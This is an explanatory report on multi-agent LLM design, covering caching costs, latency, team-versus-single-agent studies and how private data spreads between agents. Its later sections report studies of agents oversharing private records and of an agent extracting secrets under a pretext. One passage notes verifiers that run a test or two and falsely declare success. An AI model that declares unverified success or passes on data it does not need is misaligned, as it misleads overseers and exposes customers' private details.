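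Giving one specialist a cheaper model also prevents it from reusing the cached prefix, because each model has its own cache. Anthropic's lessons from April 2026 describe a conversation that has reached 100,000 tokens with Opus, a large model. Asking Haiku, a small model, an easy question at that point would cost more than asking Opus, because Haiku would have to process the conversation from the beginning. At the listed prices, this is 12.5 cents with Haiku 4.5 and 5 cents with Opus 4.7. With the newer models, Haiku is cheaper at that length. Opus 5.5 reads 100,000 cached tokens for 2 cents, and Haiku 5.5 can write them to its cache for 1.25 cents. But Haiku 5.5's prices are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so moving a slightly longer conversation costs over 6 cents. A team that chose its models based on last spring's prices should recalculate.

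### When the cache misses

Anthropic's default cache lifetime is five minutes from the start of the last request that used the entry, so the time the model spends writing its response counts too. A handoff chain keeps its cache active by making one call after another, but a coordinator's cache can expire while it waits for its specialists. If each of the three specialists takes longer than five minutes, the coordinator pays to write its long history to the cache four times, and the cost of the isolated design rises from 14.0 to 36.7 cents, more than any design in the table. Using Anthropic's one-hour lifetime for the coordinator would bring the total to about 19 cents, even though cache writes would then cost twice the ordinary input price. OpenAI's default lifetime for recent models is at least 30 minutes.

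Agents that start at the same moment can miss a cache they would otherwise share. A cache entry becomes available only once the first response begins, so three identical requests sent together are all billed at the write price. To avoid this, when Claude Code launches a batch of agents with the same prefix, it holds back all but the first for up to five seconds. Forks don't have this problem if the caller has already cached its history. Prompts below a minimum length also get no discount. The minimum is 512 tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and 1,024 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

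*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, and the wait for the first token by 13% to 31%, on long tasks with many tool calls. It tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the worked example, the handoff chain that loses its cache at each handoff still saves 70%, because each specialist reuses its own prefix over five calls. Forks save 86%, which is above the measured range partly because the example sets the cache-read price at a twentieth of the ordinary input price, when it is a tenth for most of Anthropic's models, and partly because the example assumes no accidental cache misses.

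Accidental cache misses are common enough that Anthropic treats a low hit rate in Claude Code as an incident. Its engineers have broken the cache by putting a detailed timestamp in the system prompt and by listing tools in a varying order. OpenAI describes a deployment that often forks conversations and gets more than 90% of its input tokens from the cache, but presents this only as a possible outcome. In the worked example, isolated subagents cost less than forks despite a lower hit rate (73% compared with 93%), because they read far fewer tokens in total.

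Both providers report cached and uncached input tokens separately with each response. To compare the cost of two designs, a team can run the same real cases through each, multiply the number of tokens of each kind, including output, by their price, and add the results. Token counts alone can be misleading, even between models from one provider, because Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones.

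### How long the customer waits

A handoff chain takes as long as all its calls added together. A coordinator can start several specialists at once, and the wait is then its own time plus the slowest specialist's. This helps only when the tasks don't depend on each other. In the kettle refund, the records agent needs the order number from the intake agent, and the payments agent needs the records agent's findings. The work is therefore sequential in both designs, and the coordinator adds four calls. If every call took three seconds and each specialist made two, the handoff chain would finish in 18 seconds and the coordinator design in 30.

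Extra calls take time even when the model writes little. *Agent Capsules* (2026) splits a call's duration into the time spent generating output and a fixed part, which covers the network, the provider's queue and prompt processing. Combining several agents' work in one call avoids repeating the fixed part but puts their material in a single context.

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports timings for four subagents that started together in one Claude Code programming session (*The Orchestrator's Tax*, 2026). Three took roughly 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, and the fourth was still running when he took the timings. Running in parallel, the three finished in about 12 minutes, compared with about 25 in sequence. The 25 minutes is the sum of their times, since Garg didn't repeat the work sequentially.

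The same session shows how a coordinator can lose the benefit of isolation. When Garg asked it to check on the subagents, the tool it used returned a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a later status check did the same. The coordinator reread this text on every later turn. In the worked example, if the first specialist returned a 20,000-token transcript instead of a 500-token result, the coordinator would read 58,500 more tokens in total over its three remaining calls. Two of Garg's subagents also had to learn the same part of the program separately, and he concluded that tasks which need the same background should usually go to one agent. The coordinator's output ranked the transcripts as the session's largest use of tokens, but Garg had no token records to confirm this and treats the ranking as a hypothesis.

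Some of this work doesn't need an agent. AWS's *AGENTPERF05-BP02 Implement optimized multi-agent collaboration models*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, bases the choice on whether a task requires reasoning. A tool call finishes in milliseconds, while a subagent goes through a full loop of model calls. AWS recommends a tool for anything deterministic, stateless and completed in a single step. The lookup of order 8812 meets all three conditions. A lookup tool that returned only the three facts the coordinator needs would be faster and use fewer tokens than the records agent, and would keep the rest of the database row out of every model's context. A records agent is worth using when the request is ambiguous, for example when a customer gives no order number and describes what she bought.

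AWS also warns that a coordinator can become a bottleneck because it processes every result and makes every delegation decision. AWS advises setting a time limit for each agent and a fallback, so that one slow specialist can't delay the whole job.

### Paying for separate sandboxes

An isolated context costs only its tokens, but an isolated filesystem can require renting another machine. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for a session in its hosted agent service. Agents in the same session share a sandbox, so keeping their files apart requires a separate session for each. Three specialists working in parallel for two minutes would incur about 0.3 cents in session fees if they shared a session and 0.8 cents if each had its own, both small compared with the cost of the tokens.

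Minimum charges matter more for short jobs. OpenAI lists its smallest container, with one gigabyte of memory, at 3 cents per 20-minute session. Three of them would add 9 cents to the long dispute in the worked example, over half of the isolated design's input cost. OpenAI bills eligible sessions by the minute with a five-minute minimum, which would cut the 9 cents to about 2. Anthropic's separate code execution tool also has a five-minute minimum and costs $0.05 per container-hour after 1,550 free hours a month. With three containers per refund, the free hours would cover 6,200 refunds. The payments agent may not need a container, since it only has to call one function in the shop's program.

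## How each design affects the quality of the work

With good caching, the designs differ by a few cents per case, and a single wrong refund costs more than that. Quality suffers for different reasons in each design. An agent that starts from a brief may lack a fact, a reason or a restriction that the caller knew. An agent that reads the whole history has all of these, but it also reads a lot of irrelevant text and may accept an earlier agent's mistake as fact.

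Either design could mishandle the long dispute at the support desk. Suppose the customer mentioned two weeks ago that she had cancelled her old card. The brief "refund 45 dollars on order 8812" leaves this out, and the payments agent sends the money to the old card. An agent with the full history could have avoided this, if it noticed one sentence among 30,000 tokens. Now suppose the records agent misreads a cancelled refund as a completed one and writes that the customer already has her money. In the handoff chain, the payments agent may refuse to pay, even though the database row in its context contradicts the statement. This is anchoring, where an early claim biases later judgements towards it. A brief doesn't prevent it, because the records agent would return the same false claim to the coordinator, and the payments agent would have no row to check it against.

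Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* uses the term context pollution for the build-up of material that later steps don't need. In its example, a support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault, and the lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history. A separate lookup agent would return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends isolating well-defined lookups that produce over 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task. This advice is based on experience, and Anthropic gives no measurements of how much the extra text harms the diagnosis.

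### Cognition's case for sharing everything

The best-known argument against isolated agents comes from Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent building a copy of the game Flappy Bird that assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros, the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the main agent has to combine the two.

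Yan argues that copying the original request into both subagents' briefs would not be enough, because in a real product the request develops over many messages and tool calls, any of which could change its meaning. His first principle is therefore to share the full record of what agents have done. But two subagents with the full record can still choose clashing visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. His second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results.

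The first principle favours a handoff with full history, or a fork, over an isolated subagent. The second counts against parallel work in any design, including parallel forks. Yan's default was a single agent doing the task in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history if it grew too long. He gave the example of programming tools in 2024, many of which had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misinterpreted the description because of slight ambiguities, and most tools now use one model for both jobs.

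Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that Cognition was running several agents on one task. Yan narrowed the second principle so that extra agents may contribute analysis but only one may make changes. He relaxed the first for reviewers, which now start with no shared context. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among child agents, which is harder to reconcile with having only one agent make changes. The managers wrote overly detailed instructions for code they didn't know well and assumed that their child agents could see what they saw. Child agents also failed to report discoveries that affected the others. Cognition had to address each problem separately and was still working on all of them.

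### Anthropic's research system

The day after Yan's first article, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which makes the opposite case. It describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several isolated subagents in parallel.

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

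The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind it. If the scale ends at 100%, the single agent can't have scored above 53%, so it had much room to improve. The models tested are several versions behind the current Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a stronger single agent might leave less room for improvement.

A bigger complication is that much of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens, an explanation Anthropic itself offers. Its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Separate contexts make this possible because each agent has its own limit. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget would be a fairer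 comparison. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) summarises work by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied at every fixed thinking budget except the smallest.

Anthropic's early failures support Yan's warning about briefs. The lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both researched the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by writing briefs that included an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also agreed that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks that have many dependencies or require all the agents to share the same context, and said that these include most programming tasks. The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, since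 Cognition was writing about programming and Anthropic about search.

### A controlled comparison of team designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams while holding prompts, tools and computing budget constant. A January 2026 summary, also titled *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), covered 180 configurations, and the April 2026 revision of the study covers 260. Each configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The figures below are from the April revision.

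The researchers used nine models: three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- In the independent design, three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralized design, a coordinator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
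- In the decentralized design, three agents debate for three rounds.
- The hybrid design adds messages between subagents to the centralized one.

The centralized design resembles the support desk's coordinator. None of the teams is a handoff chain, but the single agent is a reasonable substitute for one because it also works from the full history.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Highest team score reported |
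|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, centralized |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, decentralized |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, decentralized |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, hybrid |
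| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, hybrid |

The financial questions are easy to divide. One subagent can read regulatory news, another can read company filings, and a third can assess operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were available at once, and only the third agent did necessary work. The small differences in the table mean little, especially for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks and the margin of error was about 20 points.

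Coordination overhead in this study is the percentage increase in turns over a single agent's 7.2. It was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid. Under a fixed budget, more turns leave less reasoning per turn. These overhead figures may predate the two newest benchmarks, because the single-agent success rate printed beside them, 46.6%, is the average of the other four, and the average of all six would be about 45.5%.

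The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. This measure estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. By the success rates in the same table, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. Once the study accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

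Kim and colleagues' breakdown of errors bears more directly on briefs. They counted cases where an agent failed to use a fact established earlier. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. Routing work through a coordinator can therefore reduce omissions, presumably because the coordinator sees all the results together and can notice gaps. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, were more common in hybrid teams (12.4%) than in centralized ones (1.8%).

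### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these results: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A team could apply it by first running one agent on the team's own cases.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is weak. The threshold comes from a formula fitted to all 260 results and depends on two terms. One is the effect of adding agents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other reduces that effect as the single agent's score rises, but it loses significance when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The only term in the formula that remains significant shows just that results are better on tasks where a single agent also does well. The benchmarks also include exceptions to the threshold. Decentralized teams did slightly better than the single agent on Workbench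 even though it scored 63%, and centralized teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench even though it scored only 34%.

The researchers also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% alone to 50% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, and GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%. The smaller gain for the strongest single agent fits the rule. But the formula predicted the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and that design was best for none of them. The formula's 87% success rate at picking the best design was measured on configurations held back from the same benchmarks it was fitted on.

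Yang and Shi tested the rule on work much closer to the support desk, using a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that was the only one able to use tools, and a policy advisor that started with a fresh context each time. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six small or mid-sized models, and capped the tokens the team could generate based on how many the single agent used.

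The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain. With no token cap, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens to do so. The team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main way an advisor was expected to help.

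A flaw in the team makes this weaker evidence against coordinators in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its change orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this and built a fix, but they didn't run it at full scale. The result also depends on which simulator plays the customer. In the tied combination, switching to the benchmark's usual simulator gave the team a 10-point gain. Still, a real support desk could easily reproduce the flaw, because a coordinator that has never seen the refund tool's required fields will write briefs that the payments agent has to reinterpret.

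### Reviewing work and continuing it

Bengre and Curme advise isolating a reviewer but forking an agent that fixes a diagnosed fault, which matches what Cognition found. Cognition has one agent, Devin, write code and another review it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, 58% of them severe. Yan reports that this arrangement works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

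He gives two explanations for the improvement. A reviewer that sees only the changed code has to work out what it does, so it can question things the author took for granted, including a user's request for something insecure. It also has a short context, while the author may have accumulated hours of commands and failed attempts. Either could account for the improvement, and Cognition gives no figures comparing reviewers with and without the author's history. A team could separate the explanations by reviewing the same changes with the code alone, with the code and the author's reasoning, and with the code and the same amount of unrelated text. If the unrelated text harmed the reviews as much as the reasoning did, context length would explain the harm, and anchoring on the author's reasoning would matter little.

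A reviewer that starts with a clean context lacks the user's request, so it reports deliberate choices and issues outside the task as problems. Cognition has the agent that wrote the work filter the reviewer's findings, using its fuller context. Anthropic gives the verifier the requirements and the finished work, but not the history of how it was produced. It warns that verifiers without specific criteria tend to run one or two tests and declare success.

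An agent that continues the work has different needs from one that reviews it. When Cognition let a smaller model consult a stronger one, the stronger model sometimes lacked the facts for a good answer if it received only part of the context. Passing a fork of the full context was a reasonable solution, but the fork still lacked the relevant file if the smaller model had never opened it. In that case, the stronger model should have told the smaller one to read the file and ask again, but by default it often guessed. Failed attempts burden a reviewer, but they help an agent fixing a diagnosed fault because they show which repairs not to try again.

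A system can pass an agent the evidence without passing on another agent's conclusions. A checking agent at the support desk could read the original email, the order's row and the refund policy, but not the records agent's claim that the customer already has her money. It could then catch the misread refund from the start of this section, which an agent given the full history or the one-sentence brief would not reliably catch. Yang and Shi cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that verifiers able to read the conversation with the customer raised the share of airline tasks solved in all of four attempts by 6 to 12 points. Those tasks came from the same benchmark that Yang and Shi used.

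### Working from a common blackboard

A coordinator can lose details when one subagent's discovery matters to another, because it has to recognise the connection and pass the discovery on. A blackboard, an older name for a shared store, avoids this step. In Anthropic's example, if an agent reading academic papers finds an important researcher, an agent studying industry can immediately look into the researcher's company.

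The same openness can waste work. Two agents may follow the same lead, or get stuck in a loop of responding to each other's latest notes. Locks and version numbers help with duplicate work and conflicting edits, but a loop needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit, a set number of rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides when the answer is good enough. A wrong note can also bias every agent that reads it, whereas a wrong result in the coordinator design reaches one agent first.

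The large comparisons provide little evidence about blackboards. Kim and colleagues left them out because classical versions rely on structured messages rather than ordinary language. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) varied which agents could talk to each other in groups of up to 100. Agents agreed consistently only when each could talk to all the others. The study excluded a shared store because it would have let every agent see everything, regardless of their connections. The result suggests that wide visibility helps when agents have to agree, but reaching agreement is a narrower task than most.

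*AgentFugue* (2026) compares the two arrangements more directly. Its agents post their progress to a shared hub while they search, and it compares them with teams that work through a central planner. Each agent has the same tools and interaction budget. In the main comparison, the team's answer comes from the agent that reports the most confidence. Anyone copying this method should check whether more confident agents are more often correct, since agents that have read the same wrong note could all be confident in it.

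### Matching the design to the task

The first thing to check is how much the subtasks depend on each other. A designer can do this on paper by listing the decisions in each subtask that another subtask has to match. If there are none, isolated agents can work in parallel, as in the financial analysis. If there are many, as in PlanCraft or the Flappy Bird example, one agent should do the work in sequence or hand over its full history. Isolated agents can also handle steps that must happen in order, if little information has to pass between them. In the kettle refund, only an order number, an amount and a few facts pass from step to step.

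The length of an adequate brief is harder to judge in advance. One way to estimate it is to write briefs for some finished cases and give them to a colleague who hasn't seen the conversations. If the colleague keeps asking for more information, the briefs are too short. If the briefs end up containing most of the history, a handoff or fork is simpler and less likely to leave something out.

Finally, an isolated agent is better suited to a task that needs independent judgement, even when the history is short, provided the agent gets the original evidence. The table shows how these tests apply to four jobs at the support desk.

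| Job | Decisions it has to match | Adequate brief | Independent judgement? | Suitable start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 8812 | None | One sentence | No | Isolated |
| Search three product lines for similar complaints | None | A paragraph for each | No | Isolated, in parallel |
| Settle the weeks-long dispute | Earlier promises and offers | Most of the history | No | Full history |
| Check a refund before payment | The refund policy | Email, order row and policy | Yes | Isolated, with original evidence |

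When it is unclear which design would work better, a team can run the same cases through both designs and a single agent. Anthropic started with about 20 queries, which was enough when a change to a prompt could raise success from 30% to 80%. Kim and colleagues found a 20-point margin of error at that sample size, so 20 cases would not reliably reveal a difference of five or ten points between a handoff chain and a coordinator.

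## How private data spreads between agents in ordinary use

The weeks-long dispute needs an agent that has read the whole history, including whatever the customer mentioned along the way. Details of her hospital stay can reach an agent that has no use for them even if no one attacks the support desk, because one agent reads them legitimately and then passes them on in the course of its work.

### What counts as a violation

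The value alone doesn't settle whether this is a privacy violation. A customer's address is sensitive, but the records agent reads it every time it opens an order. A usable definition has to name the value, the recipient and the channel through which the value arrives. This follows Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For the support desk, the shop might write down a policy like this one:

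| Value | Coordinator | Intake agent | Records agent | Payments agent | Log files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Past purchases | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital stay | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Under this policy, a handoff chain with full history produces four violations even if no model makes a mistake. The hospital stay reaches the records and payments agents, and the address and past purchases reach the payments agent. The channel also matters, as the last column shows. The records agent may read the address in the database, but if it copies the address into a log, staff not involved in the order can read it there.

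With a coordinator, each of these four violations happens only if a model writes the value into a brief or a result, so the benefit of separate invocation depends on how often models include data they should leave out.

### What models put in their messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical scenario has a private record of 29 fields, and the task requires only three of them. Two domain experts rated how necessary each item was, and only items that both rated at least probably necessary went on the allowed list. Each of five models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. Discarding 21 incomplete runs left 4,979 pairs to compare.

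To detect leaks, the researchers searched for planted marker strings, matched patterns such as card numbers, and used a small language model to find paraphrases. On test material, the language model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. An expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

| Where a forbidden field appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
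|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final answers exposed less private data with two agents, though El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only because the coordinator received a more structured prompt. The messages between the agents exposed much more than the answers did. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that revealed none of it.

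The last row exaggerates the difference between the designs because it leaves out channels that a single agent also has. In a separate sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put forbidden data into tool inputs in 62% to 86% of cases, and into logs even more often.

In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel contained a forbidden field. An audit of the final output would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper describes output audits as missing 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs, including the many that had no leak.

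The benchmark didn't test handoffs with full history, in which every field reaches the next agent by design, so these figures aren't evidence that handoffs are safer than separate invocations. The 68.8% figure shows how often models lost the benefit of separation by passing on private data in messages they wrote themselves. The rate varied widely by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaking in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2% on the same scenarios. All five models tested are now several generations old, so a team should measure the rate for its own model.

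Half of the scenarios involved no attacker, and in those the disclosure rate for messages between agents was 69.3%, about the same as with attacks. A smaller test of four frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the gap to attacks, but its own breakdown contradicts this. The mix of scenarios may explain the gap. These results suggest that unnecessary disclosure between agents is common in ordinary use, at a rate that depends heavily on the task and the model.

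### Does it matter if only another agent sees it?

A shop owner might object that nothing has leaked when one of the shop's agents passes details of the customer's hospital stay to another. Both agents run on the same machine, possibly on the same model, and no outsider has read them. The extra detail can also help, as it did when a full history showed that the customer had cancelled her card.

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between a breach of policy, an increase in risk, and a breach of confidentiality. Their benchmark counts breaches of policy, in which an agent shares more data than the task requires. They argue that such oversharing alone may violate data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but they leave the legal question open. Oversharing also increases risk, because a compromised agent could send the excess data out or a log could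 keep it. They don't claim that every internal disclosure breaches confidentiality, and they accept that an organisation with trusted agents and secure logs might tolerate some.

The paper also defines leaks inconsistently. Its formal definition exempts fields on the allowed list, but a table of definitions treats the entire private record as off limits for internal sharing. Under the table's stricter definition, giving the payments agent an account number it needs would count as a leak, which would inflate the 68.8% figure.

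The risk in a particular system depends partly on who can read what the receiving agent writes. A payments agent that can only call a refund function with an order number and an amount has little opportunity to mention the hospital stay. If the function also accepts a free-text note that appears on the customer's bank statement, a careless note could reveal the stay to anyone who sees the statement. If another company runs the receiving agent, the data has left the shop as soon as the brief arrives, whatever the agent then writes.

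### Adding agents to the same task

A system that starts with two agents often gains more, and each added agent is another possible recipient of private data. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested what happens when a designer adds agents without widening anyone's permissions. They ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios in six arrangements, using LangGraph and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and tracked one forbidden value in each scenario.

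The original setup had only a coordinator and a worker, so the rate at which the value reached an added agent was 0% by definition. With a coordinator and six workers, the value reached an added agent in 35.3% of runs. When all agents could message each other, the rate was about 45% and hardly differed between groups of four, seven and ten. The rate was highest, at 49.9%, in a seven-agent hierarchy with one head, two sub-coordinators and four workers. The study's headline maximum of 52.2% is for the same hierarchy with an adversary inside the system, so 49.9% is the better figure for ordinary use.

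Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that adding agents affects where a value goes more than whether it leaks, because the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Their results don't fully support this, because they also report that the value reached an unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios. By their definitions, every such case is an unauthorised disclosure, so the second range shouldn't be higher than the first. The finding that values reach added agents doesn't depend on this comparison.

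The result also held for three other models, but at very different rates. Across the five larger arrangements, the rate was 57% to 66% for GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Changing the model therefore made more difference than changing how the added agents were connected.

### Relayed messages and shared state

The researchers repeated the experiment in AutoGen, a framework in which agents send each other messages. For each run of the seven-agent hierarchy, they identified the first agent to access the forbidden value and counted the steps from that agent to the nearest added agent. The table shows how often the value reached an added agent.

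| Nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| One step away | 34.0% of 341 runs | 55.9% of 297 runs |
| Two or more steps away | 2.8% of 144 runs | 60.3% of 126 runs |

In AutoGen, an intermediate agent has to repeat the value in its own message before the next agent can read it, and agents often leave it out. LangGraph keeps earlier information in shared state, so later agents can read it even if no one repeats it. This would explain why distance mattered so much in AutoGen and not at all in LangGraph. At the support desk, a coordinator that writes a brief has to retype the hospital stay for the next agent to see it, while a shared history already contains it.

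Ogundoyin and Ikram call their results consistent with this explanation but don't claim to have proved it, since the frameworks also differ in how they schedule agents and manage state. The runs in the two rows may also differ in kind, because the task could affect which agent opens the value first. A stronger test would use one framework and switch only the shared history on and off.

The same paper's comparison of eight frameworks shows that whether a system shares state or passes messages does not by itself determine whether it leaks. AutoGen, which passes messages, had the highest leakage rate at 43.38%, compared with 23.71% for LangGraph, which uses shared state. LangChain and CrewAI were also above 20%, while Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK were all below 0.7%. OpenAI's SDK had a rate of 0.48% even though its handoffs pass the full history by default.

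This is partly because the two sets of figures measure different things. The hierarchy figures are the share of runs in which a value reached an added agent, while the framework figures are the share of recorded events, including tool calls, memory writes and final outputs, that contained a forbidden value. Tool inputs and outputs had the highest rates, so the ranking depends heavily on how each framework handles tools.

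The paper reports 214,853 events in total but doesn't break them down by framework. The leak rate over all events was 21.44%, while the unweighted average of the eight frameworks' rates was 14.4%. The four leakier frameworks therefore probably produced most of the events, roughly three quarters if events were evenly spread within each group of four. The other four would then have produced only a third as many events per run, either because their agents coordinated less or because the researchers' recording software captured less of what they did.

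The recording for OpenAI's SDK could plausibly be incomplete. In a handoff, the harness passes on the history without any agent writing it into a message, so software that looks for messages between agents could find almost nothing to count. The researchers also used each framework's own coordination features, which might mean handoffs in one and delegation in another. They don't report the SDK's configuration in enough detail to tell whether its agents received the full history.

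The researchers repeated the comparison at three other temperature settings (which control how much a model's output varies), and no framework's rate changed by more than 0.41 percentage points. The gap between the two groups is repeatable, but repeating the measurement with the same recording software can't reveal what that software misses. The 0.48% rate is therefore not evidence that a handoff in OpenAI's SDK keeps a customer's details from the next agent. Logging the next agent's first request, as in the review method described earlier, would show whether it does.

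### Distance, repetition and indirect clues

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) controlled the distance between agents more closely. One agent held a private document, and another asked it for details on the pretext that the task required them. In a line of six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the questioner recovered 21.8% of the private details from a neighbour, 13.5% from two steps away, 6.4% from three and 1.3% from five. Because the questioning was a mild form of attack, these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show how distance affected leakage.

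With that model and with DeepSeek-V3.1, leakage was highest when every agent could message every other, and usually lowest when agents were connected in a line or a tree. With GPT-4o, leakage was around 1% to 5% in every arrangement, and the ranking of arrangements varied. Liu and colleagues recommend using fewer connections between agents and putting more distance between sensitive data and agents that shouldn't have it.

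That advice suits systems in which each agent passes on only what it writes, as in their experiment. It doesn't apply to a handoff chain with full history, where the third agent reads the customer's email just as the second did. This difference may also explain why trees were among the safest arrangements in their study while the hierarchy was the worst on LangGraph. The two studies also count differently, since a run counts against the hierarchy if the value reaches any added agent, while Liu and colleagues measure what one particular agent recovers.

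Both studies found that most leakage happens early. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, leakage rose sharply in the first two or three rounds and then levelled off. In a separate test of up to 20 scripted turns, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that 62% of first disclosures came in the second or third turn. Limiting conversation length would therefore prevent few first disclosures.

The wording of questions mattered more in that test. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, the value appeared in 25.9% of turns, compared with less than 3% for any other kind of turn. At the support desk, a coordinator that asks "is her address still 14 Mill Lane?" puts the address into a message before the records agent replies. The coordinator can ask whether the customer has already had a refund without including any private detail, and the records agent need only answer yes or no.

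A value can also leak without any agent stating it, if someone can infer it from several harmless outputs. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this in chains where each agent has its own secret and passes an output to the next. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the secret. If agent *i*'s output reveals at most ε<sub>i</sub> about its own secret, their theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

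```
total leakage ≤ 2^(N−1) × ε1 + 2^(N−2) × ε2 + ... + εN
```

With three agents limited to 0.1 units each, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so a system can exceed a limit that each of its agents meets. The doubling at each step is a worst case and may be too pessimistic. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent of each other. If they are also independent of the agents' other inputs, a standard result gives the plain sum, 0.3, because a later agent can't add information about a secret it never received. Real cases may satisfy neither assumption. The support desk's records all concern one customer, so an order number in one output and a town in another could together identify her.

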